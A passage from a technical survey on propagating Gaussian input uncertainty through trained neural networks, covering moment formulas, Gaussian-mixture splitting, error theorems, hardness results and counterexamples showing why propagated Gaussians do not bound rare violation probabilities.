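+ s₁s₂(1 − r²)·φ₂(a, b; r),

and subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. With zero means and unit variances, it reduces to the arc-cosine formula. For two step functions, the covariance is simply Φ₂(a, b; r) − Φ(a)·Φ(b). At zero means and r = 0.5 this equals 1/12, a correlation of one third, so a step function weakens correlations more than a ReLU does.

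A "closed form" here may include the function Φ₂, which has no elementary expression. Many software packages estimate Φ₂ by a form of Monte Carlo integration, which would defeat the purpose of a closed form. Kuang and Lin instead compute it with a one-dimensional integral evaluated at ten points.

Their formulas also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of a layer's input to its output, as in σ(Ax + b) + Cx + d. Both parts depend on x, so computing the output covariance requires the covariance between σ(Ax + b) and Cx. For jointly Gaussian X₁ and X₂, the covariance of σ(X₁) with X₂ is Cov(X₁, X₂) times the average slope of σ at X₁. For example, if x is standard normal, x and max(0, x) have variances 1 and 0.341 and covariance 0.5, so their sum has variance 1 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.341. Ignoring the covariance would give 1.341.

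*Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (2023) had addressed the same gap differently. Earlier methods did not model skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers, so the paper treats propagation as one optimisation problem over the network.

### Exact for one layer

*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, January 2026) gives the same ReLU formula and uses it to compute the exact mean and variance of the output of a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian input. Thompson and McCrory start from known moments of truncated Gaussians, and Kuang and Lin point to a 1990 paper on truncated and censored normal variables as another way to derive their own ReLU result.

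Thompson and McCrory checked the formulas on a network with 12 hidden neurons that predicts the health of lithium-ion cells from two measured quantities. Over 40 test inputs, the formula for the mean typically differed from the Monte Carlo estimate by 0.0022 with a thousand samples and 0.00007 with a million. The gap shrank almost exactly as 1/√N for both the mean and the variance, where N is the number of samples. This is the expected rate if all of the disagreement came from sampling.

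This check covers only the moments, and an approximation can match the mean and variance of a network's output but still get the tail wrong. The output of a single ReLU with a standard normal input exceeds 3 about 1,350 times in a million, compared with about 4 times in a million for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

In a deeper network, even the mean and variance are approximate, because the second hidden layer's input is not Gaussian. Thompson and McCrory describe an exact extension to more layers as harder, since it would need the full joint distribution after the second linear map.

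None of these formulas covers the softmax in attention. Wright and colleagues point out that a softmax at the end of a network is a smaller obstacle, because one can stop at the scores that enter it. Attention applies a softmax inside the network, where this isn't possible. They also cite work that rewrites pooling as linear and ReLU steps. For example, the maximum of a and b is a + max(0, b − a), which the residual formula can handle.

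Keeping covariances takes more memory as well as more time. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 variances, but its full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Kuang and Lin also correct a claim they find in some earlier work that the computation needed for covariance propagation grows only quadratically with width.

### Splitting a Gaussian into pieces

Keeping covariances would not have improved the earlier two-ReLU example, because each layer there has only one neuron. The example's error came from the shape of the distribution. Propagating cumulants beyond the covariance, or a Gaussian mixture, keeps more of that shape.

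A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussian densities whose weights are positive and add to 1. It can be lopsided or have several peaks. Alspach and Sorenson (1972), in *Nonlinear Bayesian estimation using Gaussian sum approximations*, noted that such a sum can approximate another density arbitrarily closely.

To propagate a mixture through a layer, one passes each piece through separately and keeps its weight. This step adds no error, because the true output distribution is the same weighted sum of the pieces' output distributions. Error enters when a Gaussian replaces each piece's output. This error is small for narrow pieces, because the function is nearly straight over the short range each one covers, and a straight function turns a Gaussian into a Gaussian. A ReLU bends only at zero, so only pieces near zero become noticeably non-Gaussian. A piece centred at 2 with standard deviation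 0.25 is eight standard deviations above the bend and passes through essentially unchanged, while a piece of the same width centred at −2 becomes essentially zero.

The first step is to split a wide Gaussian into narrower pieces. *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Filter Based on Statistical Linearization* (Huber, 2012) replaces a standard normal with two pieces of weight ½, centred at 0.5 and −0.5, each with variance 0.75. The mean stays at 0 and the variance stays at 1, with 0.75 coming from the width of the pieces and 0.25 from the distance between their centres. A finer split could use 33 pieces with centres c spaced 0.25 apart from −4 to 4, each with standard deviation 0.25 and weight proportional to exp(−c²/1.875).

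The table shows both splits applied to the earlier network, which passes a standard normal through a ReLU to give z, then passes z − 1 through a second ReLU.

| Pieces | Mean of final output | Variance of final output | Chance that z exceeds 3, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 99 |
| 33 | 0.083 | 0.068 | 1,340 |
| True values | 0.083 | 0.068 | 1,350 |

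Two pieces remove a little under half of the error in the mean and the variance, but the tail is still more than ten times too thin. With 33 pieces the results are nearly exact. The pieces near 1, where the second ReLU bends, are about four standard deviations above the first ReLU's bend, so they are still almost perfectly Gaussian when they reach the second ReLU.

Splitting also introduces a small error, because the two-piece mixture matches the mean and variance of a standard normal but not its exact shape. After the first ReLU, the mixture gives z a mean of 0.402 instead of 0.399. Huber measures this difference while splitting and stops if it exceeds a user-set limit.

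### Where to split, and when to merge

The main difficulty with mixtures is the number of pieces. Splitting one input into 33 pieces is easy, but splitting each of ten inputs that way produces 33¹⁰ pieces, more than a thousand trillion. The number also grows exponentially with depth if every layer splits the pieces again, so splitting each piece in three at each of ten layers produces 59,049 pieces.

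Adaptive methods therefore split only where it helps. Huber fits a straight line to the function over each piece, measures how far the function departs from the line, and combines that error with the piece's weight to choose which piece to split. He then splits it in the direction where the departure is largest. In one test, a variable ξ went through a curved function, and independent noise w was added to the result. A rule that always split along the direction of largest variance used nearly half of its splits on w, which entered linearly and needed none. With 64 pieces, the KL divergence from the true density was 0.026 under this rule and 0.002 under Huber's, compared with 0.201 for a single piece.

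*Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting* (2024) compared further rules for choosing the split direction and similarly found that the best ones accounted for both how uncertain a direction is and how strongly the function curves along it.

Merging limits the number of pieces. To merge two pieces, one replaces them with a single Gaussian that has their total weight and their combined mean and covariance. The combined covariance is the weighted average of the two covariances plus a term for the distance between the means. For example, merging Huber's two pieces gives back the standard normal.

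Merging is also moment matching, so it loses some of the shape that splitting preserved. Splitting before each ReLU and merging everything into one Gaussian right after gains nothing, because the ReLU formulas already give the exact moments for a Gaussian input. For splitting to help, the method has to keep more than one component until the next nonlinearity.

Huber also notes that many pieces end up with weights close to zero, and that deleting them does little harm. That is reasonable for tracking a moving object, where the aim is a good estimate of its position, but risky for estimating the probability of rare failures. If the violation probability is one in a million, a piece with weight 0.00001 could contain all of it, and a rule that favours heavy pieces may never split that piece finely enough to detect it.

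### From tracking to neural networks

Engineers developed these techniques for state estimation. In *Recursive Bayesian estimation using Gaussian sums* (1971) and a paper the following year, Sorenson and Alspach represented the uncertain state of a system as a sum of Gaussians. *A Bayesian Filtering Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2017) notes that exact filtering with mixtures generally makes the number of terms grow exponentially, and reduces the mixture after every prediction and every measurement. Each prediction multiplies the number of terms in the state by the number in the noise, so without reduction, a state with 8 terms and noise with 2 give 16 terms after one prediction and 32 after two.

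Huber tested adaptive splitting on a simulated vehicle, tracked by radar, whose initial heading was very uncertain. Filters that kept 8 or 32 pieces after each reduction gave the best position estimates. A filter that used 10,000 random samples was nearly as accurate but took much longer. The unscented filter was by far the fastest, but its estimates diverged. The state had only three variables, and only the heading needed splitting in the prediction step.

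Adaptive mixture methods can also work across a neural network's layers instead of time steps. *An Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Method for Nonlinear Uncertainty Propagation in Neural Networks* (2021) uses a KL criterion at the activation layers to identify the components that the nonlinearity distorts, and splits them. A Purdue University dissertation, *Data-Driven Uncertainty Analysis in Neural Networks with Applications to Manufacturing Process Monitoring*, applies an adaptive mixture scheme to recurrent networks as well, where the components pass through time.

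Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, use Wasserstein distance to decide when to split. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. They prove that their estimates of the output distribution converge as the approximation becomes finer, and report highly accurate densities with a reasonable amount of computation compared with Monte Carlo sampling. Convergence does not by itself bound the violation probability in any single run. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, compute a certified error for networks with random weights, though they measure it in Wasserstein distance.

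The compute needed for a mixture is roughly the number of pieces times the compute needed to propagate one. If each piece carries only variances, propagating 33 pieces takes little compute, but each piece then has the same error with shared inputs as in the averaging example. If each piece carries a full covariance matrix, propagating 33 pieces takes as long as about 100,000 sampling runs, going by the timings Kuang and Lin give for a network with five layers of 400 neurons.

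Sampling is the extreme case of a mixture, with components of zero width placed at random. With 100,000 runs, it would estimate an event of probability 0.00135 with a relative standard error of roughly 9%, whatever the shape of the distribution inside the network. Mixtures have the advantage when the uncertainty lies mainly in a few directions, because a few well-placed components can then replace a very large number of samples.

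## Theorems about the error

We can solve the small networks in the earlier examples exactly and measure the error of each estimate. We can't do this for larger networks, but a theorem could bound the error in advance for a whole class of them. How useful it is for estimating a violation probability depends on which networks it covers and on the measure it uses to compare the true output distribution with the Gaussian. Two distributions can be very close by one measure and still give a rare event very different probabilities.

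### No practical family passes through ReLU layers unchanged

If the output of a ReLU layer always belonged to the same family of distributions as its input, one could compute the output distribution exactly by updating the family's parameters layer by layer. Macdonald and Wäldchen proved that no practical family has this property. A family here is a set of distributions over vectors of d numbers, described by n parameters, in which small changes to the parameters make small changes to the distribution. For example, the Gaussians over two numbers have five parameters: two means, two variances and a covariance. A family is ReLU-invariant if sending any member through any ReLU layer, with any weights and biases, gives another member.

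According to the theorem, if a family is ReLU-invariant, then either every layer is a single neuron (d = 1), every member puts all its probability on finitely many points, or the parametrisation is not locally Lipschitz. In the last case, there are parameter values near which the change in the distribution cannot be bounded by any fixed multiple of the change in the parameters.

The proof works by counting parameters. ReLU layers can project a distribution onto a line, cut the line into intervals and bend it into a chain of straight segments. The weights set the length of each segment. If the distribution's support is infinite, the chain can have any number of segments. Describing a chain with 50 free lengths takes 50 numbers, so a family with 20 parameters can't contain all such chains unless its parametrisation resembles a space-filling curve, which covers a whole square with a single line.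 Requiring the parametrisation to be locally Lipschitz rules this out.

Macdonald and Wäldchen also constructed an example of each exception. The family with finitely many points is essentially Monte Carlo sampling, because each point passes through the network exactly and the number of points never grows. Gaussian mixtures with a fixed number of components have finitely many parameters and are not among the exceptions, so a method that propagates them has to approximate somewhere.

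The theorem does not quantify the approximation error. It also concerns all choices of weights together, so a family of distributions can still pass unchanged through one particular network. For example, Gaussians stay very nearly Gaussian in a network whose ReLUs are almost always on.

### Exact propagation is hard

The next obstacle is computational. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT exists only if P = NP.

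Feischl and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, turn a formula with n variables into a ReLU network with n inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden layers. Steep ramps push each input towards 0 or 1, and later layers compute the formula's ORs and then its AND. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 0 on every input. If some assignment does, the network outputs 1 whenever every input is within η of its value in that assignment, for a constant η below ½ chosen in advance, so the average output over uniformly random inputs is at least ηⁿ.

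An algorithm that computes that average to within less than half of ηⁿ could therefore solve SAT. With η = 0.4 and 50 variables, ηⁿ is about 10⁻²⁰. The violation probability p has the same gap. If U contains the outputs above ½, then p is 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least ηⁿ for a satisfiable one.

Kuang and Lin cite this paper for the stronger claim that exact integration is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments. The argument above only shows how to tell whether a satisfying assignment exists, but the same network can be used to count them if the ramps are steep enough. As η approaches ½, the network outputs 1 on nearly all of the corner around each satisfying assignment and 0 on all of the corner around every other assignment. Its average output then approaches the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so multiplying the average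 by 2ⁿ and rounding gives the count.

The argument also works for Gaussian inputs. One extra layer can clip X + ½ to the range from 0 to 1, after which a satisfiable formula gives an average output of at least 0.46ⁿ when η = 0.4. The problem remains hard even with few inputs. Feischl and Zehetgruber fold a single input back and forth over many layers until it encodes all n variables, so the depth grows instead of the input dimension.

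Unless P = NP, moment propagation and every other deterministic polynomial-time method must each have an error above ηⁿ/2 on some of these networks. But the hard cases all depend on exponentially small differences. If a network's output lies between 0 and 1, averaging 2,500 random runs estimates its mean with a standard error of at most 0.01, however large the network is. The hardness result is therefore a reason to doubt claims that a fast method gives accurate probabilities for very rare events in every network, but not claims of accuracy to within a percentage point.

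A theorem about accuracy can avoid the hardness by covering fewer networks. For example, networks with one hidden layer have exact moment formulas, and Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center proved their accuracy result on average over random weights.

### Why a pre-activation may be close to Gaussian

The usual argument for treating pre-activations as Gaussian is the central limit theorem, since each pre-activation is a sum over many outputs. When the terms are independent, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error in the Gaussian estimate of the probability that the sum falls below a threshold. The same bound holds for every threshold and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of terms.

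For 1,000 independent copies of a ReLU output with standard normal input, the bound is about 0.03, which is small enough to be useful for events with probability 0.25. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take roughly 900 billion copies.

The actual error is often much smaller than the bound, but relative to the probability being approximated, it is largest in the tails. The sum of those 1,000 outputs exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations about 2.6 times as often as a Gaussian does, even in this favourable case where the moments are exact and the outputs are fully independent.

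Weak dependence between outputs can cause a larger error in the Gaussian approximation than limited width does. Suppose each of the 1,000 outputs is a component shared by all of them plus an independent component, and the shared component has 1% of the variance. Any two outputs then have a correlation of only 0.01, but the shared component accounts for 91% of the variance of an equally weighted sum. If the shared component has the skewness of a ReLU output, 1.64, the sum has a skewness of about 1.42, compared with 0.05 for independent outputs. Covariance propagation computes the variance of this sum correctly but misses its skewness.

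A better-known set of theorems concerns networks with a fixed input and random weights. As the width goes to infinity, the distribution of the output at that input, over draws of the weights, becomes Gaussian. These theorems do not directly support moment propagation with a noisy input, where the weights are fixed and the input varies.

In a network with a single standard normal input X, one very wide hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases, the output at any given input is close to Gaussian over random weights. Once the weights are fixed, the output is one slope times X when X is positive and another slope times −X when X is negative. In half of all draws of the weights, the two slopes have the same sign, so the output has the same sign for every nonzero X and its distribution over X is not close to Gaussian. Widening the layer doesn't change this, because all the hidden neurons depend on the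 same single input.

The central limit argument for a fixed network therefore needs many inputs that vary separately, and weights that mix them so that no shared component dominates. Random weights with a high-dimensional input can satisfy these conditions, at least in the early layers. Training tends to violate them because it often makes neurons respond alike. If the inputs include pictures with and without a stop sign, the distribution of a pre-activation that sums a hundred stop-sign detectors has two peaks. A few very large weights can also make the sum non-Gaussian, since its distribution then resembles that of its largest terms.

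### The best Gaussian for a single ReLU

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It would be the ideal measure because it bounds the error in any violation probability. Kuang and Lin cite one theorem that uses it, from Petersen and colleagues' *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024). The theorem shows that, for a single ReLU neuron with a Gaussian pre-activation, linearisation gives the best Gaussian approximation in total variation distance.

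For the proof, let the pre-activation have mean m > 0 and standard deviation s. The ReLU outputs exactly zero with probability Φ(−m/s). A Gaussian with nonzero variance assigns no probability to the value zero, so its distance from the true distribution is at least Φ(−m/s). Linearisation leaves the pre-activation's Gaussian unchanged, and that Gaussian attains this bound because it matches the true distribution on every positive output. If m < 0, linearisation puts all the probability at zero, so its distance is Φ(m/s), which is less than one half, while every Gaussian with nonzero variance is more than one half away.

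For the same neuron, then, moment matching is best by the KL criterion and linearisation is best in total variation. With m = 1 and s = 1, the output exceeds 3 in 2.3% of cases. Linearisation gives exactly this figure, while moment matching gives 1.3%. The true mean output is 1.083, which moment matching gets right and linearisation puts at 1. With m = −1 and s = 1, linearisation assigns zero probability to positive outputs, which occur 15.9% of the time.

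Even the best Gaussian approximation can be poor. At m = 1 and s = 1 the minimum distance is 0.159, and it falls to one in a million only when m is at least 4.75 standard deviations from zero, where the neuron is practically always on or always off. The error is larger for whole layers. Among 20 independent neurons with m = s, at least one outputs exactly zero in 97% of cases, but linearisation gives this event probability zero. The theorem also assumes a Gaussian input, so it does not apply to the next layer.

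### Error rates when the input varies only a little

Kuang and Lin proved a result for multi-layer networks using a weaker distance between distributions. They write the input as a fixed mean plus a fixed Gaussian noise vector times a small scale ε. Their distance, d₄, is the largest difference between a test function's averages under the two distributions, over all smooth test functions whose first four derivatives are bounded by 1.

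For one layer with a smooth activation function, the d₄ distance between the true output and the moment-matched Gaussian is at most a constant times ε⁴. Linearisation generally has an error of order ε². Halving the noise scale ε therefore divides the moment-matching bound by 16 and the linearisation error by about 4.

The proof expands h as a Taylor series around the mean output. The constant, linear and quadratic terms depend only on the mean and covariance, which the two distributions share, so they cancel. The cubic term involves the third central moment, the average of (Y − mean)³. To leading order, the output is a linear function of Gaussian noise, which is symmetric, so the ε³ part of this moment is zero. The cubic term is therefore of order ε⁴, like the quartic term.

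Linearisation gets the mean slightly wrong, so its error appears already at the linear term. For one sine neuron, Y = sin(1 + 0.1ξ) with ξ standard normal, the true mean is 0.8373 and linearisation gives 0.8415, an error of 0.0042. Moment matching gets the mean and variance exactly right, and its first error is in the third central moment, which is about −0.00007.

For deeper networks, Kuang and Lin bound the error after layer k by C times the error after layer k − 1, plus the new error from replacing layer k's output with a Gaussian. The factor C measures how much the layer can amplify the d₄ distance, and depends on the size of the weights and the first four derivatives of the activation function. Since the new error at each layer is of order ε⁴, the total error is also of order ε⁴.

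The factors multiply, however. A purely linear layer that can double the length of a vector can multiply a fourth derivative by 2⁴ = 16, so C is 16. If every layer were like this, the bound would multiply the first layer's error by about 65,000 in a five-layer network and by more than 10²² in a 20-layer network. Actual errors need not grow this fast, because the bound assumes the worst case at every step. The February 2026 version of the paper has a similar recursion in Wasserstein distance, where the amplification factor is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a distance. Kuang and Lin call that bound loose.

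The theorem does not cover the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, or step functions, whose values jump, because their higher derivatives are not bounded. Kuang and Lin derive their ReLU moment formulas as a limit of increasingly sharp GELUs, but the fourth derivative and the error bound both grow without limit as the GELUs sharpen. The ε⁴ rate can also fail. When a ReLU's pre-activation has mean zero and standard deviation ε, its output has a third central moment of 0.33ε³, so the error in d₄ is of order ε³.

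Kuang and Lin also tested the rate on a deep network of sine neurons with three inputs, reducing the input variance from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸, and report that the experiment supports the theorem. They measured the error as the KL divergence between the propagated Gaussian and a Gaussian with the mean and variance of about a million sampled outputs. This checks the mean and variance but not the shape of the output distribution, including its tails.

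### From smooth averages to violation probabilities

A violation probability is the average of a step function that is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones. A step function has no bounded derivatives, so d₄ does not apply to it directly. The standard remedy is to replace the step with a smooth ramp.

Suppose an output Y is unsafe above a threshold t, and let G be the propagated Gaussian. Take a ramp that climbs smoothly from 0 at t − d to 1 at t. Its average under Y is at least the true violation probability, and its average under G is at most the probability that G exceeds t − d. The difference between the two averages is at most d₄ times the size of the ramp's largest derivative. A ramp of width d must have a fourth derivative of at least 384/d⁴ somewhere, and for the widths in question this is the largest of the four. With the gentlest possible ramp, the result is

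P(Y > t) ≤ P(G > t − d) + (384/d⁴) · d₄.

A wide ramp makes the first term too large, because it counts many safe outputs as unsafe. Narrowing the ramp fixes this but multiplies the second term by 10,000 for every tenfold reduction in width.

The table shows this calculation for a Gaussian estimate with standard deviation 1 and a threshold five standard deviations above its mean, which gives an estimated violation probability of 0.29 per million. The calculation assumes a proven d₄ distance of 10⁻⁸, which would be very small.

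| Ramp width d | P(G > t − d), per million | Smoothing term, per million | Upper bound on p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,350 | 0.24 | 1,350 |
| 0.8 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 384 million | none (above 1) |

The best choice of width gives an upper bound of about 23 per million, roughly 80 times the estimate. No choice of width gives a useful lower bound, so the true probability could be zero. With a Wasserstein distance, the smoothing term grows only as 1/d, but it still matters when p is tiny.

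The bound in the table is valid only because the table assumes a value for d₄, which Kuang and Lin's theorem doesn't supply. The theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks as ε goes to zero, but they don't compute the constant, so we have no number to put into the formula for a particular network and level of camera noise. They list the probability of misclassification under Gaussian noise among the possible uses of their method, but the theorem doesn't bound the error in that probability because it is the average of a step function.

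The argument still fails as the noise shrinks. If the unsafe threshold is fixed, p falls much faster than ε⁴. For an output with standard deviation ε and a threshold 0.5 above the mean, p is 3 × 10⁻⁷ at ε = 0.1, where ε⁴ is 10⁻⁴. At ε = 0.05, p is below 10⁻²³ and ε⁴ is still 6 × 10⁻⁶. If the threshold instead stays a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, the ramp has to narrow in proportion to ε, so the factor 1/d⁴ cancels the ε⁴ and the bound on the probability does not improve.

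The sine neuron above shows how large the error in the tail can be when d₄ is small. The third central moment of its output is only −0.00007, but because the standard deviation is also small, at 0.054, the skewness is −0.46. Under the moment-matched Gaussian, the chance of an output more than five standard deviations below the mean is 0.29 per million. The true chance is about 35 per million, more than 120 times higher.

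## Counterexamples: why a propagated Gaussian does not bound a violation probability

Among a few networks small enough to solve by hand, moment propagation overestimates the violation probability on some and underestimates it on others, sometimes by dozens of orders of magnitude. Its estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, and multiplying it by ten would not make it a sound upper bound.

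### A unit that never fires

Kuang and Lin designed a network to make their own method fail. A step function turns a standard normal input X into a hidden value of 0 or 2, each with probability one half. A second step function fires only if the hidden value is above 3, which never happens, so the output is always 0.

The hidden value has mean 1 and variance 1, and moment propagation computes both correctly. It then replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%, so the method estimates a 2.3% chance that the unit fires, although the unit cannot fire.

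The network multiplies the second unit by a weight α. The propagated output has mean 0.023α and standard deviation 0.149α, so with α = 1,000 the estimate is 23 ± 149 for an output that is always 0. Kuang and Lin point out that increasing α can make the error arbitrarily large. The estimated violation probability depends on where the violation starts. For any positive α, the final Gaussian gives 0.07% if a violation is an output above α/2 and 56% if it is any output above 0. The true probability is 0 in both cases.

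An overestimate is harmless to someone who only needs an upper bound, but it could lead an engineer to reject a safe network. It also shows that the estimate is not a lower bound.

The error occurs because the Gaussian gives probability to hidden values that no input produces, such as 3.5. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes this as a general problem. A network can contain consistency checks on its own activations, which every real input passes. An approximate distribution that includes impossible activations will fail some of those checks, and the resulting estimate can be unrelated to the network's actual behavior. The second unit in Kuang and Lin's network works like such a check.

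If a method allows only activations that some input produces, its estimate is exact for some set of inputs, so it can be above zero only if that set includes a violation. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and no feasible computation can tell which. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a uniformly random input gives 1 is 1/(2N), but the restricted method has to report zero unless it has found an input where the function is 1.

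### A rare switch

For an error in the other direction, suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 when its standard normal input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. A violation is an output above 0.5. The true violation probability is 0.00135, or about one run in 740.

The unit's output has mean 0.00135 and standard deviation 0.0367, and moment propagation computes both exactly. The threshold of 0.5 is 13.6 standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian with these moments exceeds it with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴². This underestimates the true violation probability by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁸.

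The error does not depend on the jump in the step function. Two ReLUs can build a ramp,

max(0, X − 2.5) − max(0, X − 3.5),

which is 0 for X below 2.5, rises with slope 1, and stays at 1 for X above 3.5. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when X exceeds 3, so the true probability is still 0.00135. The ramp has mean 0.00195 and standard deviation 0.0324, and covariance propagation computes both exactly. The threshold is now 15.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the estimate falls to about 10⁻⁵³. All the weights in this network are 1 or −1.

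### Rare triggers with large effects

A realistic network's output also varies for reasons other than the rare switch h. Suppose the output is B + J·h, where J is the size of the jump the switch causes and B is an independent standard normal variable representing all other variation. A violation is an output above 10. B almost never exceeds 10 on its own, so for any jump of 20 or more the true violation probability is 0.00135.

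| Jump J | Standard deviation of output | Estimated violation probability | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.24 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00135 |
| 50 | 2.09 | 0.000001 | 0.00135 |
| 100 | 3.81 | 0.0048 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 36.7 | 0.41 | 0.00135 |

These networks differ only in the size of the jump. A jump of 20 barely widens the output distribution, so the Gaussian puts almost no mass above 10 and greatly underestimates the violation probability. A jump of 1,000 widens the distribution so much that the Gaussian puts 41% of its mass above 10, about 300 times the true probability.

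This matters if the estimate is also a training target. The Alignment Research Center suggests choosing the Gaussian input distribution that maximises the estimated probability of a catastrophe, then training the network to lower that estimate. In the table, shrinking the jump from 100 to 20 lowers the estimate by 13 orders of magnitude without preventing any violations. The Center presents the layer-by-layer approach mainly as an illustration and calls it fundamentally flawed.

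It also notes that losses based on the KL divergence favour typical behaviour. A "lethality" feature inside a network could be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for modelling ordinary inputs. Because the KL divergence is an average, representing such a feature well would do little to reduce it. The Center makes this point about a method that learns features, but moment matching minimises the same divergence.

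Rare switches also occur in trained networks. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with random weights to predict the size of French motor insurance claims. They computed its output distribution exactly using characteristic functions (Fourier transforms of probability densities) and compared it with the result of deterministic variational inference, the moment-propagation method of Wu, Nowozin and colleagues. For drivers with a poor claims history, deterministic variational inference underestimated the probability of a claim above 80,000 euros by a factor of 10⁸. Sampling did no better with 1,000 draws and matched the exact calculation only with 10¹¹ draws.

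Thompson and colleagues explain that a few rarely active neurons often dominate predictions in the tail. The error is large partly because their model takes the exponential of the network's output, which magnifies differences in the output's tail.

### Cantelli's inequality

Exact moments do give a sound bound, through an inequality that Francesco Paolo Cantelli published in 1928 and that goes back to work by Chebyshev in 1874. If Y has mean m and standard deviation s, and t is above m, then

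P(Y ≥ t) ≤ 1/(1 + v²), where v = (t − m)/s.

The inequality holds for any distribution that has a mean and a variance. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) gives a short proof. Let Z = (Y − m)/s, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and consider the quantity

((1 + vZ)/(1 + v²))².

The quantity (1 + vZ)²/(1 + v²)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ v, so its average is at least P(Z ≥ v). Since Z averages 0 and Z² averages 1, that average is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²). Therefore P(Z ≥ v) ≤ 1/(1 + v²).

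For the rare switch, v is 13.6 and the bound is 0.0054, four times the true probability. For Kuang and Lin's hidden value, the threshold of 3 is two standard deviations above the mean, so the bound is 0.2. This bound is correct but loose, because the true probability is 0.

No bound computed from the mean and variance alone can improve on Cantelli's inequality. *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (2010) notes that equality holds for a variable that takes only the values v and −1/v, with probabilities 1/(1 + v²) and v²/(1 + v²). The rare switch is such a variable after shifting and rescaling, so Cantelli's inequality gives the true probability that its output is at least 1, which is 0.00135.

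### Where soundness is lost

Suppose the rare switch is followed by another layer, with a second unit that outputs 1 when the first unit's output exceeds 0.5. The second unit copies the first, so it also outputs 1 with probability 0.00135.

Moment propagation computes the second unit's mean and standard deviation from the Gaussian that replaced the first unit's output. The results are 3 × 10⁻⁴² and about 1.6 × 10⁻²¹, while the true values are 0.00135 and 0.0367. Putting the propagated values into Cantelli's inequality gives a "bound" of about 10⁻⁴¹ on the probability that the second unit exceeds 0.5, but the true probability is about 10³⁸ times higher.

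Cantelli's inequality holds for every variable that has the mean and variance used in the inequality, but the second unit's output does not have that mean and variance. The moments computed for the first unit's output are correct because its input is Gaussian. The calculation becomes unsound when a Gaussian replaces that output, and no inequality applied at the end can make it sound again.

Carrying the bound forward instead of the Gaussian preserves soundness. By Cantelli's inequality, the first unit exceeds 0.5 with probability at most 0.0054, so the second unit's mean is at most 0.0054. A nonnegative output exceeds 0.5 with probability at most twice its mean, so 0.0108 is a sound bound for the second unit. Each further copy of the layer doubles the bound, and after eight doublings it is above 1. Proofs through many layers tend to become loose in this way.

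### Adding a safety margin

An engineer who knows the Gaussian's tail is too thin might add a margin, for example by moving the threshold three standard deviations closer to the mean before computing the probability. This often helps. In the earlier example of one ReLU with a standard normal input, it raises the estimated chance of an output above 3 from 4 in a million to about 73,000 in a million. The true figure is 1,350 in a million, so the new estimate is much too high but on the safe side.

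For the rare switch, the margin lowers the threshold from 13.6 to 10.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian estimate is still only 2 × 10⁻²⁶. A margin of 11 standard deviations would be enough for this switch. But if a switch fires once in a million runs, the threshold of 0.5 is 500 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian estimate without a margin has more than 54,000 zeros after the decimal point. This distance grows without limit as the switch gets rarer, so no fixed number of standard deviations is enough for every switch.

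Financial risk managers often assume that losses are Gaussian when they estimate the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small probability. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) finds that Cantelli's inequality allows a loss broadly 3 to 4 times as large as this estimate. The ratio is 3.2 for a probability of 2.5% and 4.3 for 1%. For one in a million, however, it is about 210, because Cantelli's inequality allows a loss 1,000 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.75 for a Gaussian. Correcting a Gaussian estimate with such a ratio also requires the true standard deviation, which moment propagation does not supply beyond the first hidden layer.

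A more elaborate rule based on the estimate cannot work either, because the estimate can be tiny when the violation is certain. Let a step function turn a standard normal input into a hidden value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Four step units in the next layer can then produce an output that is 1 if the hidden value is within 0.001 of 0 or of 1, and 0 otherwise:

step(h + 0.001) − step(h − 0.001) + step(h − 0.999) − step(h − 1.001).

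The true output is always 1. The matched Gaussian, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, has only 0.19% of its probability inside those two narrow windows. The propagated output therefore has mean 0.0019 and standard deviation 0.044, and the estimated probability that it exceeds 0.5 is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Narrower windows make the estimate even smaller. Any rule that turns these estimates into sound upper bounds would have to return 1 for all of these networks, however small the estimate.

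### Keeping the full covariance

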